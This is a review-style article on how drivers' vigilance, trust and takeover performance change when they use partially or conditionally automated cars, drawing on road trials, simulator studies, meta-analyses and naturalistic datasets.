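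Reagan and colleagues compared these ten drivers, group A, with two later groups who borrowed the same cars. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on side tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming. It covers driving above 25 mph (40 km/h) on motorways and similar roads.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
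|---|---|---|---|
| Side tasks in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Side tasks with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Side tasks in manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Side tasks with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Analysed hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Analysed hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

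Groups A and B started cautiously, with about half as much side activity under Pilot Assist as in manual driving. By the last two weeks, the odds of side activity with the system had risen by a factor of 4.4 in group B, which was statistically significant, and 3.3 in group A, which narrowly was not. In the first two weeks, group C's drivers were already busy with something else for nearly a third of their time with Pilot Assist, about twice their rate in manual driving, and this hardly changed afterwards.

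Group C drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups and used the automation more. In their training, the researchers emphasised the benefits of Pilot Assist and demonstrated it themselves, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limitations. Volvo dealers had also updated the software. An update in 2017 appeared to keep the lane centring active on stretches of road where it had previously dropped out, and another in 2018 made the hands-on-wheel warning more urgent. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may lead people to take up side tasks sooner. That is plausible, but the trial can't separate the effect of frequent driving from the effects of the training or the software.

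The hours in the table suggest another explanation. In the first two weeks, drivers in group A averaged about 10 minutes of analysed driving with Pilot Assist and drivers in group B about 14 minutes, compared with two hours in group C. Group C may have gone through the same cautious phase, but too early for a two-week average to show it. Over the whole month, drivers in group A averaged about 16 minutes with the system. Their actual use was somewhat higher, because the researchers left out other roads and footage too dark to analyse. Even so, the change "after a month" may have come after less than an hour of use, so the difference from the ten minutes on the motorway near Munich may be smaller than it appears.

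The same small numbers make the results for groups A and B uncertain. Group B's 24.7% comes from 0.6 hours of driving shared among ten people, or about nine minutes of side tasks in all. Nearly all of that time was spent eating, grooming and doing similar activities, so one or two long meals could account for much of the increase. Group C's figures come from far more driving, but they show a high level of distraction with no clear change over time.

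Group B's results also depend heavily on which behaviours researchers count. Its drivers kept at least one hand on the wheel practically all the time, and their use of electronics with Pilot Assist fell from 6.7% to 1.3%. Neither measure suggests that they became less careful. The increase appeared only because the researchers also counted activities such as eating and grooming.

IIHS linked the first group's behaviour to growing trust, and Reagan and colleagues also treated trust as part of the explanation. But they reported no trust scores, so the trial shows that attention slipped in two groups but doesn't establish that trust rose. Drivers may also have become used to the borrowed car and forgotten about the cameras. In groups A and C, side tasks became more common in manual driving too, with odds about 1.4 and 1.5 times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two. Greater comfort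 with the car could explain part of the change, although in group A the increase was much larger with Pilot Assist.

The percentages may not apply to newer cars. Pilot Assist in the 2017 S90 monitored the driver through the steering wheel, so someone who kept a hand on the wheel could look down at a phone without triggering the reminder. A car that also tracks the driver's gaze would probably have interrupted many of these side tasks. But newer systems may also steer more smoothly and disengage less often, so drivers may become comfortable with them sooner.

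## Can drivers stay vigilant while the car drives?

Besides trust, long periods of monitoring can weaken a driver's attention. Psychologists have known about this effect, called the vigilance decrement, since the 1940s, but it is harder to show how far it applies to someone supervising a Level 2 car. Two of the main ways of testing drivers seem at first to give opposite answers.

### Mackworth's clock

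The British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed more targets the longer they watched their screens. In an experiment he published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened only now and then. These double jumps were easy to see for anyone paying attention, but in a two-hour session people missed more of them after the first half-hour than during it.

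McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 papers on vigilance in partly automated driving. They report that performance on vigilance tasks declines mostly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. If drivers follow the same pattern, a five-minute test would miss most of the decline, while an ordinary motorway trip would be long enough to include nearly all of it. A rest restores much of the lost performance, so the decline can start again on every trip, whereas trust carries over between trips.

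Monitoring a car on a motorway is quite different from watching a clock face, though. Cabrall (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks researchers set in driving experiments, and major differences between simulator and road studies. Mackworth's result is a good reason to expect drivers' vigilance to decline, but it can't show by how much.

### Why detection declines

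According to depletion theories, watching for a rare signal is hard work that gradually uses up a limited supply of attention. People who have just done a vigilance task tend to describe it as demanding and stressful, and performance declines more on harder versions. According to underload theories, the task gives people almost nothing to do, so their arousal falls and they respond to the signal late or not at all. Mind-wandering theories are a type of underload theory in which people still have plenty of attention but direct it to their own thoughts.

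These theories are hard to tell apart in practice. McWilliams and Ward found that researchers had attributed the same signs, such as slower responses and more frequent blinking, sometimes to mind-wandering and sometimes to passive fatigue, the tiredness that comes from having too little to do. Heart rate may help distinguish the two. Studies outside partly automated driving link mind-wandering to a higher heart rate, but several driving studies found a lower heart rate under automation, which fits passive fatigue better.

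The theories also suggest different remedies. An overloaded driver needs fewer demands, while an underloaded one might benefit from an extra task.

### Seeing less or responding less

When a driver reports fewer hazards, she may have become worse at telling hazards from harmless events, or she may want more evidence before she reacts. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms (responses to harmless events) as well as hits (responses to real hazards). Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of event apart, is

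*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

and the criterion, which expresses reluctance to respond, is

*c* = −½ [*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]

The function *z* converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.282. A driver who guesses has a *d′* of zero. A positive *c* means that she tends to hold back from responding, and a negative *c* means that she responds readily.

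Suppose a driver responds to 90% of hazards and 5% of harmless events at the start of a simulated drive, and to 70% of hazards and 1% of harmless events by the end.

Start: *d′* = 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.93, and *c* = −½ (1.282 − 1.645) = 0.18

End: *d′* = 0.524 + 2.326 = 2.85, and *c* = −½ (0.524 − 2.326) = 0.90

The driver now misses three times as many hazards, mainly because she has become less willing to respond. Her sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell hazards from other events, has barely changed. A researcher who counted only hits would probably conclude that she had stopped noticing hazards.

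The criterion, *c*, is more closely related to trust than the other measure. A driver who has watched the car handle hundreds of events has some reason to expect it to handle the next one, and to wait for stronger evidence before acting. Overtrust would raise *c* in the same way, but so would boredom, and a rise in *c* doesn't show which of them caused it.

In Mishler and Chen's *Boring but Demanding*, 117 participants with an average age of about 20 watched a 45-minute video that simulated a partly automated drive. An oncoming vehicle passed about every two seconds, and participants had to press the space bar if it crossed the centre line. Of the 1,350 vehicles, 68 crossed it. Between the first and last quarters of the drive, the share of these crossings that participants caught fell from 98.7% to 93.8%, and their average response time rose from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds.

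Applying the formulas above to these group averages shows that *d′* fell from about 4.2 to 3.6 and *c* rose from about −0.15 to 0.25. Mishler and Chen also found both changes using related measures, so the viewers had become less able to spot hazards as well as less willing to respond. Part of the rise in *c* may come from the practice session, in which hazards appeared nearly twice as often per minute.

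The experiment also tested the competing theories. One group heard eight simple general-knowledge questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. Another heard eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 mph, and a third heard none. Underload theories predict that both sets of questions will help drivers detect hazards, while depletion theories predict that both will make detection worse. The general-knowledge group detected 98.0% of hazards, and the other two groups each detected 94.5%.

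Mishler and Chen concluded that depletion and disengagement both contribute. They argue that any question makes the viewer more alert, but searching the road for the answer takes visual attention away from the hazards, so the two effects cancel out. This is plausible, but a theory with two causes that can offset each other would fit almost any result. Another limitation is that participants pressed a space bar in front of a monitor, with nobody at risk.

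### What each test does to the driver

Any test that gives drivers an extra task may change the attention it is meant to measure. This matters especially for vigilance, because even a small task might help a bored driver stay alert.

| Test | What the driver does | Load it adds | How it may change attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard detection | Brakes, steers or presses a button when a hazard appears | Little, if the response is part of normal driving | Frequent hazards keep the driver alert |
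| Detection response task | Presses a finger switch at each light, tone or vibration | Small but constant | May prevent underload |
| Psychomotor vigilance task | Presses a button as soon as a visual signal appears, often for ten minutes | Too much to combine with driving | A break to take the test may revive the driver |
| Thought probes | Reports what they were just thinking about | A brief interruption | Drivers who expect a probe may watch their own thoughts |
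| Physiological signals | Wears sensors or faces a camera | Almost none, apart from discomfort | Probably little |

Hazard detection is the closest test to what a Level 2 driver has to do, but real hazards are rare, and a test that made them equally rare would produce very little data. McWilliams and Ward describe a simulator experiment with 30 people and only two critical events per drive, which found no significant difference between manual and automated driving. Adding more events gives more reliable results, but it also makes drivers more alert than they would be on the road.

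The detection response task, defined in the international standard ISO 17488, avoids this problem because it uses no hazards. The driver presses a switch in response to a signal that comes every three to five seconds, and slow or missed responses indicate that the driver has little attention to spare. Researchers disagree about whether the task itself interferes with driving. If it does add load, it may also hide the decline in vigilance, because pressing a switch about 15 times a minute keeps the driver occupied.

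The psychomotor vigilance task is a standard test of sleep loss. Researchers run it before and after a drive and look mainly at lapses, which are usually defined as responses slower than half a second. The test is therefore better at detecting a sleepy driver than one who is wide awake but bored. EU law has a separate requirement for drowsiness warnings.

Of these tests, only thought probes include direct questions about cognitive disengagement. McWilliams and Ward cite a simulator experiment in which drivers reported more mind-wandering near the end of a 42-minute automated drive than after the first five minutes. They also warn that the probes themselves can change how often people's minds wander.

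Physiological signals interfere least, but their meaning is often unclear. The electroencephalogram (EEG), for example, records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Some researchers interpret stronger alpha waves, at 8 to 12 cycles per second, as a sign of higher workload, while others interpret them as a sign that the driver is taking in less of the scene.

Brain responses to sounds can show where attention goes over short periods. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, 20 people heard a series of tones, some of them unusual, during five-minute simulated drives. Their brains responded less strongly to the tones during automated driving than during manual driving, even though they rated automated driving as less mentally demanding. The attention that automation freed did not seem to go to the tones. Five minutes is early for a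 classic vigilance decrement, so some of the loss may come from having less to do, regardless of how long the drive lasts.

### Forty minutes of looking for hazards

The best-known demonstration that vigilance declines under automation comes from Texas Tech University. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people monitor the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. Their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reported that they detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning. Participants also rated the monitoring demanding and stressful, which fits the depletion explanation better than the underload one.

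A 2019 follow-up made monitoring harder for some people by making events more frequent and hazard locations less certain. Mishler and Chen report that detection was worse when demands were higher. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reported a decline of up to 21% after 40 minutes.

Neither result shows that automation was to blame, because people can also lose vigilance when driving manually. The Texas researchers addressed this in 2022 by comparing separate groups of manual and Level 2 drivers, 26 people in all. According to the summary in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), the two groups did not differ significantly overall, but performance declined more in the Level 2 group as the drive went on. Those drivers became worse at telling hazards from harmless events and gave more false alarms.

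Participants gave more false alarms, whereas the driver in the worked example held back and gave fewer. The increase suggests a real loss of sensitivity, and perhaps that people respond to anything doubtful because they no longer trust their own judgement. Each group had only about a dozen people, and the average age was 19, so the result needs to be repeated before anyone applies it to drivers in general.

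### Six to eight weeks on Utah roads

Strayer, Cooper and colleagues at the University of Utah tested drivers on real motorways for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. For *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), they recruited 30 people who had never used Level 2 automation. After training, each person drove one of five models, from Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan, on a straight, busy motorway and a winding one through the mountains, with and without the automation on. The drivers then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks and repeated the test.

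During each drive, a small device on the driver's forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a switch worn on one finger against the steering wheel. A press counted as a hit if it came between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the vibration began. Drivers took an average of 354 milliseconds to respond in a parked car and 450 while driving, so the task was sensitive to the demands of driving.

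| Average response time (milliseconds) | First session | After 6–8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight motorway, manual | 431 | 419 |
| Straight motorway, Level 2 | 476 | 439 |
| Mountain motorway, manual | 435 | 434 |
| Mountain motorway, Level 2 | 483 | 479 |

Drivers responded more slowly with the automation on and missed slightly more vibrations. By the usual interpretation of the task, supervising the car took more attention than driving it. After the weeks of commuting, the difference in response time between Level 2 and manual driving shrank from 45 to 20 milliseconds on the straight motorway, but only from 48 to 45 in the mountains. Strayer and colleagues concluded that drivers may at first give the road more attention under automation, and that they give it less with practice, at least where the driving is easy.

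Practice at pressing the switch can't explain the whole change, because responses in manual driving on the straight motorway improved by only 12 milliseconds, compared with 37 under Level 2. But all these differences are small, and with about 59,000 recorded presses, even tiny effects are statistically significant. The presses also came from only 30 people.

EEG recordings from the same drives showed no effect of automation or practice. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, since one of the two EEG measures didn't clearly distinguish driving from a memory task in a parked car. A researcher also sat in the car throughout the tests, which probably made drivers behave more carefully.

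Cameras recorded the drivers on their commutes. The drivers had the automation on more than 70% of the time, and the cars issued more warnings as the weeks passed. They also did more side tasks over time, but the increase was about the same in manual driving, so the drivers may just have become comfortable in the car. They reported feeling more at ease letting their minds wander, but their trust in automated systems did not appear to influence how attentive they said they were.

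### How both results can hold

Greenlee and colleagues found that drivers detect less as an automated drive goes on, but the Utah drivers seemed to pay more attention with automation than without it. The researchers measured different things over different periods, so the results conflict less than they appear to.

The Texas participants looked for hazards for 40 minutes without a break. Each Utah drive lasted about 15 minutes, judging by the number of vibrations, and drivers pulled over between drives so the researcher could check the electrodes. Strayer and colleagues averaged the responses within each drive, which would hide any decline during it. They did find a change over weeks, but it concerns learning rather than time on task.

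Drivers can also work hard and still detect less over time. The Texas drivers described their task as demanding while they were getting worse at it, as depletion theories predict. Someone supervising an unfamiliar car may work hard at the start and tire later as a result.

Slow responses to the vibration are also ambiguous. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, show that researchers have interpreted them in opposite ways. Under the ISO standard, a slow response indicates a busy driver, but other researchers have treated slower responses under automation as a sign of low workload and declining alertness. A driver watching the lane markings closely and one who is half asleep could have the same average response time.

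The timing of the slowdown helps separate these cases. In a 2023 road study by Biondi and colleagues, which the review includes, 71 drivers spent about 160 minutes at the wheel. Response times under Level 2 and manual driving did not differ overall, but they lengthened faster under Level 2. In a one-hour simulator experiment with 48 people, responses were slower under Level 2 only after 40 minutes, when alpha waves had also strengthened. A vigilance decrement is the better explanation, because those drivers are unlikely to have paid closer and closer attention to an uneventful road.

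Vasta and Biondi combined results from 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no overall difference in mental workload between manual and partly automated driving. But drivers looked away from the road and took up side tasks more often with the automation on. Some drivers may work harder under automation while others disengage, or the same drivers may do first one and then the other, and these changes could cancel out in the average. The finding therefore doesn't show that automation leaves any particular driver's workload unchanged.

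The faster responses after six weeks may also mean either that drivers had become complacent or that they had learned to supervise the car with less effort, as people do with most skills. The detection response task measures spare attention, so it doesn't show whether drivers are still paying enough attention to the road.

### Drivers who see the hazard and still hit it

These tests all rely on the assumption that a driver who notices a hazard will respond to it. Lee and colleagues checked this by recording gaze and reactions separately. In their study, 48 people drove along simulated city streets at 30 mph, sometimes manually and sometimes with hands-off Level 2 automation. The researchers told them that the system could not detect hazards, so they would have to take over to avoid a collision. About once a minute, a pedestrian approached the road or an oncoming car prepared to turn across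 it, and half of these events developed into actual hazards.

Drivers looked at the real hazards about equally early in manual and Level 2 driving, but they braked or steered between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds later with the automation on. At 30 mph, a car travels about 13 metres in a second. When driving manually, people often reacted before the pedestrian stepped out or the car began to turn, but under Level 2 they tended to react only afterwards. They were also less likely under Level 2 to react to pedestrians who stopped at the kerb.

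Some of the difference may come from how Lee and colleagues defined a reaction. They counted any steering movement of more than two degrees, and manual drivers steer all the time. Level 2 drivers also had to move their hands to the wheel first. A vigilance decrement is an unlikely cause, because each drive lasted only about nine minutes and was full of events.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) found that some drivers crashed even though they were watching the road. The researchers, who worked for Volvo Cars, ran three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions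 about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent these crashes either.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the threat but wrongly predicts that the car will deal with it. In signal detection terms, these drivers may have had perfect sensitivity. The problem was overtrust more than vigilance, because the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour and given them no reason to doubt it.

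The 28% figure is uncertain. With 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 39%, and some drivers may have thought a garbage bag wasn't worth an emergency manoeuvre. A test track also feels safer than a motorway, so drivers may have expected the organisers to make sure the car stopped. That doubt wouldn't apply to the San Antonio crash, but the driver there was mostly looking elsewhere.

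A driver who wrongly expects the car to brake could still pass most vigilance tests, because she would respond promptly to vibrations and press a button as soon as a stopped car came into view.

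## What does a driver's takeover reveal?

A takeover test can catch a driver who sees a stopped car but waits for the automation to brake, because she passes only if she brakes or steers in time. In most takeover experiments, however, her car sounds an alarm first, so she knows that the automation won't cope. The meaning of her takeover therefore depends largely on whether she was responding to the alarm or to the stopped car.

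### From the request to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 120 km/h while its driver reads a phone. The car detects a blocked lane and issues a takeover request seven seconds before it would hit the obstacle. Researchers can time her response at several points, as in this invented example:

| Stage | What researchers record | Time after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes to road | First look at the road ahead | 0.8 seconds |
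| Hands to wheel | First touch of the steering wheel | 1.6 seconds |
| First input | Steering of more than 2 degrees, or the brake pedal pressed more than 10% | 2.5 seconds |
| Stable control | Gaze and steering back to the driver's normal pattern | 20 seconds |

Takeover time usually runs from the request to the driver's first input. If the car makes no request, the time runs from when the hazard appears. The seven seconds are the time budget, the time from the request until the car reaches the obstacle or another limit of the system.

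The thresholds for a first input come from *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles on Level 3 driving. Other researchers measure takeover time up to when the driver presses a button or puts her hands back on the wheel, so two experiments can report different takeover times for the same behaviour.

Drivers take much longer to regain stable control than to make a first input. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues had 20 people answer trivia questions on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove. The participants took control an average of 4.1 seconds after a request, but their gaze often needed more than 20 seconds to return to normal, and their steering took up to 30 seconds to settle. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that drivers may be vulnerable for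 15 to 25 seconds after taking control.

The delay in gaze is probably shorter than it looks, because gaze was averaged over a 17-second window. If the window covered the preceding 17 seconds, a driver who looked up immediately and never looked away would still have needed about 12 seconds to reach the 70% threshold.

A fast takeover can also be a bad one, so researchers measure its quality as well:

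- minimum time to collision, the lowest value of the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed;
- peak acceleration, which shows how sharply the driver braked, accelerated or swerved;
- lane position, which shows how far the car strayed from the middle of its lane;
- crashes.

A car 50 metres behind a lorry and travelling 40 km/h faster has a time to collision of 4.5 seconds. Measures of takeover quality can conflict. A driver who brakes very hard may keep a long time to collision but give the driver behind too little time to react. Crashes matter most, but small experiments usually produce too few to compare groups.

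Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, scored 466 takeovers by 57 drivers on ten measures. The drivers worked on a memory task in a simulated Level 3 car, which gave them seven seconds' notice of a crash ahead. Three measures were reaction times, four described the car's movement, and three were the drivers' own ratings of the time available, the risk and their performance.

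Drivers who had been more alert and aware of the road looked up and pressed the button for manual driving sooner. Takeover time and the sharpness of braking and steering depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far a driver's ability exceeds the demands of the task. Neither awareness nor spare capacity helped predict minimum time to collision once the model included facts such as age and experience. A driver's score on one measure is therefore a poor guide to their score on another.

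The result for spare capacity needs some caution because drivers rated their own ability and the difficulty of the task after each takeover. A driver who had just braked hard may have rated her ability lower as a result.

### What makes drivers slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants, provides the broadest evidence on how quickly drivers take over. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The table shows the average differences between conditions compared within the same study.

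| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| A phone or other device in the hand | 1.33 seconds slower |
| A visual task with the hands free, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |

Drivers take longer when they have more time, so a long takeover time may mean only that the driver was in no hurry. In a study by Schwarz and colleagues, the car gave drivers 30 seconds' notice to take over before a motorway exit, with a more urgent warning every ten seconds. Some drivers took over after about 8 seconds, but the largest group, though clearly able to respond sooner, waited for about 22, until just after the third warning.

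Most of these results come from Level 3 and may not carry over to Level 2. Only 62 of the 520 average takeover times in the meta-analysis came from Level 2, and only 34 came from conditions without a takeover request. Zhang and colleagues also left out experiments that required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, as many Level 2 cars do. Nearly all the studies used simulators.

After adjusting for other differences, Zhang and colleagues estimated a takeover time of 1.62 seconds at Level 2 and 2.15 seconds at Level 3 when an urgent request included a sound. Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching the road already, which probably explains part of the difference. But these estimates come from experiments, and someone who has had the car for a month may watch less closely.

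Liang and colleagues review how much notice a Level 3 car should give before the driver must take over. Researchers have recommended between 5 and 15 seconds, and experiments often use 7. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended notice was on average 6 seconds longer than the average takeover time. They propose that cars should predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer.

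The review also suggests that takeovers get better and then worse as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash, and with too much, they may dismiss the request as a false alarm. The review presents this as a qualitative curve, without fitting it to data. None of this helps a Level 2 driver in a silent failure, because her time budget depends on how early she spots the problem.

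### The slowest one in twenty

The average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. Most people take over within a few seconds, but a few take much longer, so the distribution has a long right tail. According to *Real-Time Estimation of the Distribution of Brake Response Times* (2014), which concerns manual driving, several studies have found that reaction times fit a lognormal distribution well, meaning that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve.

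Suppose takeover times have a median of 2.5 seconds and a sigma of 0.5, where sigma is the standard deviation of the logarithms. One driver in twenty then takes longer than

2.5 × *e*^(1.645 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7 seconds

At 120 km/h, the car covers 83 metres in the median takeover time of 2.5 seconds and 190 metres in 5.7 seconds. The mean of 2.8 seconds does not show this 107-metre difference. With a time budget of seven seconds, about one driver in 50 would hit the obstacle before touching the controls, and others would start too late to avoid it.

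A sigma of 0.5 is realistic. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time was about 1.12 times the median in the 14 studies that reported both, which corresponds to a sigma of 0.48 if the times follow a lognormal distribution. They also found that conditions with longer average times had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. Holding a phone may therefore delay the slowest drivers by much more than the average of 1.33 seconds.

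Even the full distribution of takeover times leaves out drivers who never respond, because they have none. An experiment's average can therefore look reassuring even though several participants drove straight into the obstacle.

### Requested takeovers, voluntary takeovers and silent failures

| Type of takeover | Who detects the need for it | When timing can start | What a prompt response shows |
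|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The car | At the request | The driver can respond to an alarm |
| Voluntary | The driver | Often at no clear point | The driver wanted control, perhaps only to leave the motorway |
| After a silent failure | The driver | When the hazard appears or the car starts to go wrong | The driver noticed the problem and acted |

Drivers can choose an easy moment for a voluntary takeover. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) reports a virtual-reality experiment on Level 3 driving in which drivers' control of speed and steering varied more after mandatory takeovers than after voluntary ones. A smooth voluntary takeover is therefore weak evidence that the driver would cope in an emergency.

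*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* attributes silent failures to three causes: a malfunction, a limit the system does not detect, and an object it misclassifies or fails to classify. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites earlier research in which drivers braked later and took over less well after silent failures than in manual driving.

Hand position seems to matter a great deal when drivers take over. *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better?* (Hussain, Large and Harvey, 2025) reports a Level 2 driving experiment in which drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car drifted out of its lane. At 120 km/h, a car would travel 160 metres in the extra 4.8 seconds.

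Drivers can respond quickly and still fail to keep the car in its lane. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator experiment in which a Level 2 system reached its limit in a bend. Drivers took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, including the time to get their hands to the wheel. They would look like good drivers if judged by takeover time alone, but all 32 ended up in the oncoming lane.

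It is hard to surprise people with a silent failure in an experiment. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the simulated car headed towards a collision with a motorcycle in every automated drive. The researchers had warned participants that the system might cause collisions and that they would need to intervene. The experiment is therefore useful for studying how people take control, but it can't show whether a trusting owner would notice the same failure on an ordinary trip. Repeating the failure reduces the surprise further, since drivers in the meta-analysis were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first.

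### Why responding to an alarm is not the same as noticing

The hardest part of a Level 2 driver's job is to notice a hazard, realise that the car is not dealing with it, and decide to act. An alarm alerts her to both the hazard and the car's failure to deal with it, and strongly suggests that she should act. A driver who had been daydreaming, or who firmly expected the car to brake, could therefore respond to an alarm as quickly as someone who had been watching closely.

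Suppose 20 drivers approach a stopped car and get no alarm. Sixteen brake after three seconds on average, and four crash without braking. Another 20 drivers get an alarm, and all of them brake, after 2.4 seconds on average. The alarm's main benefit is that it prevented four crashes, but a researcher who compared only the takeover times would conclude that it saves 0.6 seconds, close to the figure in the meta-analysis. That comparison leaves out the four drivers who never braked, and a test of overtrust needs to find them.

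The same reasoning applies to reminders from a driver monitor. *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) reports that 27 drivers were highly responsive to attention reminders during 354,768 miles of Level 2 driving. This is good evidence that people obey reminders, but it does not show what they would have noticed without them.

### Takeovers on the road: Super Cruise

A 2023 study of General Motors' Super Cruise shows how drivers respond to real takeover requests. Fourteen people from the Boston area each drove a Cadillac CT6 for a month and covered 5,514 miles in total with the hands-free system on. The system initiated 265 deactivations, about one every 21 miles, though the number per driver ranged from none to 52. Three-quarters of the deactivations happened in daylight and 91% on dry roads. Construction zones and tunnels accounted for only 3.4%, and slip roads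 for 3%.

The researchers analysed the 187 deactivations in which they could see the driver's eyes and hands and the system had been on for at least ten seconds. Before the request, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time. Those with their hands off took 2.4 seconds to start steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on the wheel.

That difference of 0.6 seconds is about what it takes to move a hand to the wheel. In Hussain and colleagues' test of a silent failure, hands-off drivers were 4.8 seconds slower, far longer than that movement takes. The two studies differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that hands-off drivers lose most of that time in noticing the failure, a delay that tests miss when the car requests a takeover.

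Drivers took longer to return their eyes to the road than their hands to the wheel. The share of drivers with at least one hand on the wheel levelled off after 1.5 seconds. But in the ten seconds after a request, drivers looked at the road 69% of the time, down from 80% before it, while looks at the instrument display rose from 6% to 24%. Their attention to the road began to recover only 6.1 seconds after the request. They were probably trying to work out what the car had just done when they most needed to watch the traffic.

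These takeovers were gentler than emergency ones. In 89% of the deactivations, the car kept controlling its speed, and Super Cruise also kept steering until the driver took over. The system had detected in every case that it had reached its limit, so the study contains no silent failures.

### Takeovers on the road: 364 drivers

The largest of these datasets comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). It contains 16,446 clips of Level 2 systems switching off, from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. The cars carried equipment based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In about two-thirds of the clips, this equipment only recorded while the factory system drove, and in the rest, the equipment drove the car. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the system switches off to ten seconds after.

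About 60% of the clips showed the driver turning, changing lanes or stopping for a traffic light or sign, so a count of all deactivations would be a poor measure of danger. Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver carried on in lane or behind another vehicle. Choosing these clips took some judgement, and reviewers who relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels 79% of the time.

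In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, usually by less than a tenth of a second. Often the driver switches the system off by pressing the brake. Reaction time therefore can't be measured from the moment of deactivation, and the clips contain no takeover request to measure it from instead.

The danger often increased after the driver took control. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds afterward than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Wang and Zhou counted a conflict as resolved when, for at least a second, time to collision had returned to its earlier level or the car had stopped closing.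 By their estimate, half the conflicts were resolved within 2.1 seconds and about three-quarters within five.

A falling time to collision does not necessarily mean that the driver is braking too gently. If *s* is the gap and *c* the closing speed, time to collision starts to rise only when the car slows, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than

*c*² / *s*

The car 50 metres behind the lorry would have to brake at about 2.5 metres per second squared to keep the time to collision from falling. Steady braking at 1.5 metres per second squared would also avoid the lorry, with about 9 metres to spare, but the time to collision would fall at first. A researcher who saw only that fall might wrongly rate the takeover as poor.

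Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers that their screening had flagged as possibly dangerous. In 323 of them (43%), the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. Another vehicle cut in suddenly in 82 cases, and 122 involved a sharp bend. In 97 of the rapid approaches, a vehicle clearly visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or did not match it. These 97 cases are the most likely silent failures in the dataset, although the recordings can't show what the factory system itself had detected.

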